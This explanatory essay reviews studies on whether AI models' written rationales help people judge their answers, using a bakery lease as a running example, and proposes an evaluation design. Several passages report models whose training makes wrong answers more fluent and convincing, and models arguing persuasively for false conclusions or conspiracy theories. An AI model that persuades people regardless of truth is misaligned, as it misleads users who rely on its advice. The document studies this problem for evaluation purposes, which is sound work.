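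The researchers also followed two small models through their training. Preference training, which rewards the answers people prefer, lowered one model's score for missed errors on school mathematics from 0.717 to 0.602. The final stage of training raised it to 0.656. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes wrong answers more fluent and so removes clues that they are wrong.

Their appendix supports this. For both models and all four sets of questions it covers, preference training lowered the average of the two cells for wrong answers by about 2 to 8 percentage points and raised the average of the two cells for right answers. The increase was large enough to raise the overall score in six of the eight cases. One would expect this pattern if the training made every answer more convincing, whether or not it was right.

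### What made mistakes easier to catch

Zhu and colleagues then had a model rewrite rationales without changing the answers. Rewriting them with numbered steps, formal wording or simpler wording had mixed effects, and all three lowered scores on school mathematics.

Making a model's least confident answers sound uncertain barely helped. The researchers varied how many answers they reworded. If the model's confidence were a good guide to its mistakes, hedging only some answers should have worked best. Instead, the best choice was usually to hedge all of them or none, and the gain was typically below 0.02.

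Comparing answers worked better in mathematics. A model compared each rationale with alternative answers to the same problem, then rewrote it to show where the reasoning might be wrong. Scores rose in all six tests, by 0.024 to 0.083. The method didn't work reliably on factual questions, where each claim in a rationale may need checking separately. There, a stronger model checked the claims one by one, and the rewritten rationale flagged any that the model found false or couldn't verify. This raised scores by 0.026 to 0.086.

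Both successful methods added information that the original rationale lacked. The bakery owner could try the comparison by asking for several separate analyses of the lease and then a list of the points where they disagree. Fact-checking would help with the rent, but a checker would have to mark the five-year sales forecast as unverifiable.

Since nearly all these results come from AI raters, the researchers compared the raters with 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of judging mathematical solutions. Each student judged eight answers without rationales and eight different ones with them. The students' accuracy was 0.836 without rationales and 0.809 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 150 judgements in each condition. Their agreement with the AI raters was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

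The students did well with the answer alone, so the rationales could add little. When the AI raters had to judge immediately, rationales raised their accuracy from 0.550 to 0.848. The bakery owner may be more like those raters, because the owner can't work out future sales independently. But nobody can yet score the owner's judgement of a sales forecast.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in law. Researchers can check whether an argument leads more people to the right answer on an easy question, but hard questions have no agreed answer, so researchers need other methods for those.

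### Waiting for the answer

For forecasts, researchers can have readers rate the written reasons before the outcome is known, then check whether the forecasts with better-rated reasons were more accurate.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used over 55,000 suitable forecasts with written reasons from a tournament on world politics that ran from 2011 to 2015. Other forecasters had rated the reasons for 5,190 of these without seeing the accompanying probability. Their ratings correlated at just 0.07 with accuracy. Raters strongly favoured longer reasons (a correlation of 0.62), although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. They also gave little weight to extreme confidence, which was one of the better signs of a poor forecast.

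Luck keeps all such correlations low, because a sensible forecast of 10% will still look bad one time in ten. Even a forecaster's accuracy in the previous season correlated at only 0.13 with the accuracy of a single forecast. The correlation for ratings was higher in a second dataset, at 0.19, and rose to 0.40 when the researchers averaged the ratings over many forecasts by the same person. People could therefore learn little from one set of reasons but a fair amount from dozens by the same forecaster.

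People wrote all of these reasons, and a careful style is weaker evidence of correctness when it comes from a language model, so the correlation could be lower for an assistant. Questions that resolve within months may also call for different reasoning than a decision about a five-year lease.

### Borrowing an answer from experts

Researchers can test whether an assistant's reasons help people judge its answers by using questions that specialists can answer but most users can't. They get the specialists' answers, keep them hidden, and check whether other people judge the assistant's answers more accurately with its reasons than without them. The experiment with engineering entrance exams worked this way. For the lease, accountants could settle whether a break-even calculation is right, and shop owners could then judge an assistant's version of it with or without its reasons.

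Experts' explanations can also be used to grade the reasons themselves. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, took 84 false health claims that misrepresented real studies, each with a published review by experts. They split GPT-5's explanations into 158 lines of reasoning. Only 19.0% matched a line in the experts' reviews, but 81.6% were acceptable once the researchers also counted reasoning that the cited study supported and that was enough to reject the claim. Accepting only reasons the experts gave would have rejected most of the acceptable reasoning. AI models, including GPT-5, did much of this grading, so the 81.6% figure may be too high.

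The main weakness of this approach is that it selects questions experts can answer. Reasons that help people check a break-even calculation may not help them judge a forecast that accountants would disagree about.

### Planting errors

Without knowing whether a recommendation is right, researchers can still test whether readers notice a flaw in the case for it. They can take a rationale they have checked carefully, introduce one mistake, and show the original to some people and the altered version to others.

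In *Critical or Compliant?*, a study of moral judgements about everyday scenes, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one AI-written rationale each and asked whether it contained an error.

| Version of the rationale | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| A missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| A made-up detail | 66.3% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |

Omissions were the hardest errors to notice and the most common in rationales that models write unprompted. Leaving something out barely lowered people's average agreement with the verdict, from 4.21 out of 7 to 4.00. A confident tone made people less likely to report errors but didn't make them agree more. An owner is therefore more likely to catch an assistant that gives two different rents than one that never mentions the missing break clause.

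Someone who reports an error may be objecting to a part that is correct. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) avoids this problem by asking participants to point to the mistake and say what kind it is.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own, and asking people to look for an error makes them more alert than usual. The method also can't detect a bad forecast unless it contains a flaw someone thought to plant.

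### Asking the same thing differently

If an assistant gives a shop a 70% chance of success and, when asked another way, a 50% chance of failure, at least one of those estimates must be wrong. Researchers can look for such conflicts even if the outcome is years away, by asking related questions in separate conversations and checking whether the answers are consistent.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) ran ten kinds of consistency check on models that are now old and compared the results with the accuracy of the models' forecasts. The simplest check was whether a model gave the same answer when a question was reworded. Models that were more consistent on this check also tended to forecast better, but the correlation was 0.57 on questions from forecasting websites and only 0.13 on questions based on news articles.

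A check on conditional probabilities did much better, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. It uses the rule that

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose an assistant gives a 70% chance that the offices near the new shop stay full, and an 80% chance that the shop succeeds if they do. It should then give a 56% chance that both happen. If it gives 40% when asked directly, the owner can tell that its estimates are inconsistent without waiting five years to see how the shop does.

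These correlations compare whole models, and better models tend to be better at everything, so the correlations don't show that a consistent answer is likely to be right. Adjusting a model's forecasts to make them consistent didn't reliably improve accuracy. A model that answered 50% to everything would pass the rewording check every time.

Consistent answers can also be consistently wrong. When Ghafoor and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 detailed instructions and the full study, it gave the same verdict on all three attempts at every claim, yet identified only 44.58% of the false claims as incorrect. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten models stayed consistent between producing something and later judging it. The more consistent models repeated more of the medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. With only ten models, this pattern may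 not hold generally, but it is a good reason not to treat consistency as a sign of accuracy. An owner who finds a conflict knows that at least one answer is wrong, but finding none is only weak reassurance.

### Arguing for the opposite answer

Researchers can also test whether an assistant argues just as convincingly for the opposite answer. They have it argue for one answer to some readers and for the opposite answer to others, then compare how many readers each argument persuades.

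*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether persuasion tracks correctness, using a quiz that paid people for correct answers. Each question had two possible answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued in a live chat for one chosen at random. Quiz takers chose the answer it argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. For human persuaders, who were paid for succeeding, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%, a ratio of 2.4. Claude was therefore more persuasive than the humans, but a quiz taker's agreement with it was weaker evidence that the answer was right.

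Part of the gap between right and wrong answers comes from what quiz takers already knew. If 71% of them would have answered correctly on their own, Claude's arguments raised support for the answer it defended by about 17 percentage points, whichever side it took. A study like this therefore needs a control group that takes the quiz alone, as this one had.

True arguments may be no more persuasive on average than false ones. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), models that argued for conspiracy theories changed people's beliefs as much on average as models that argued against them, although arguments against them produced more very large changes.

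The test is useful even when nobody knows the answer. Suppose an assistant is asked whether a new bakery will break even in its second year. The assistant convinces 80% of the readers who see its case that the bakery will, and 64% of those who see its case that it won't. One of the two conclusions must be false, so the assistant can convince at least 64% of readers of something false. Whichever conclusion is true, the likelihood ratio for this question is at most 80/64, or 1.25.

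A large gap would be harder to interpret, because one side may be more familiar or more pleasant to believe without being true. The model may also write a weaker case when told which side to argue, or refuse to write one. In the conspiracy study, one model refused most requests to promote the theories, which protects users but makes its two sets of arguments hard to compare.

### An evaluation for business advice

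Researchers could combine these methods to test advice like the bakery owner's. The decision to sign also depends on each owner's values, so researchers would first have to narrow the advice to a forecast, such as whether a second shop will cover its costs in its second year.

**Sample.** The researchers would collect about 250 leases that independent food shops signed at least three years ago. They should find these through property records, because asking shops that are still open would leave out the failures. For each lease, they would assemble what the owner knew on the day of signing, including the rent, the footfall and the first shop's accounts, and remove the names. An assistant without web access would read each file, forecast yes or no, and write its usual rationale. The researchers would then pick 120 forecasts, half right and half wrong. Each half would contain as many yeses as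 noes, so that a participant would gain nothing by always being optimistic.

**Conditions.** Six hundred people who run other small shops would each judge 12 forecasts, with a summary of the file in front of them and a bonus for every correct judgement. Chance would put them into three equal groups:

- **Forecast alone:** participants see the assistant's forecast.
- **Rationale:** participants see the forecast and the assistant's reasons for it.
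- **Reversal:** participants see the opposite forecast and the assistant's best case for that.

The main outcome would be the average of two percentages: the share of right forecasts that people accept and the share of wrong forecasts that they reject. The table shows the scores for invented results.

| Invented result | Right forecasts accepted | Wrong forecasts accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
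| Forecast alone | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Rationale that helps | 65% | 45% | 60% |
| Rationale that only persuades | 75% | 65% | 55% |

In the last row, owners accept far more of the assistant's advice but are no better at telling which advice is right. Surveying them on how useful they found the rationale would probably not reveal this.

The researchers should commit in advance to a smallest gain worth having, such as 5 percentage points, and count it against the rationales if the results rule out a gain that large. A 5-point gain is modest, raising the chance that an accepted forecast is right from 55% to 59% in the table. With 2,400 judgements in each group, the study could measure the gain to within about 3 points if every judgement were independent. In practice the margin would be perhaps 5 points, because people will tend to make the same mistakes about the same shop.

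The reversal group would help explain such a result. If people accepted the case for the opposite forecast as often as the assistant's usual case, its reasons would be persuading them whether or not the forecast was right. Because all the groups judge the same shops, this comparison would also show whether wrong forecasts were hard to catch only because those shops were unusually hard to judge.

Rationales could also fail because nobody could have predicted these shops' results. To test this, the researchers could give the full files to a few dozen accountants who work with retailers and ask them to judge the same forecasts. If the accountants clearly beat the owners who saw only forecasts, the files contained useful information that the assistant's reasons failed to convey. If the accountants did no better, even an excellent rationale might not have helped, and the owners would have learned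 not to rely much on anyone's forecast.

The study would cover only signed leases, because a shop that never opened has no sales to compare with a forecast. It might therefore miss the worst proposals, which sensible owners had already turned down.
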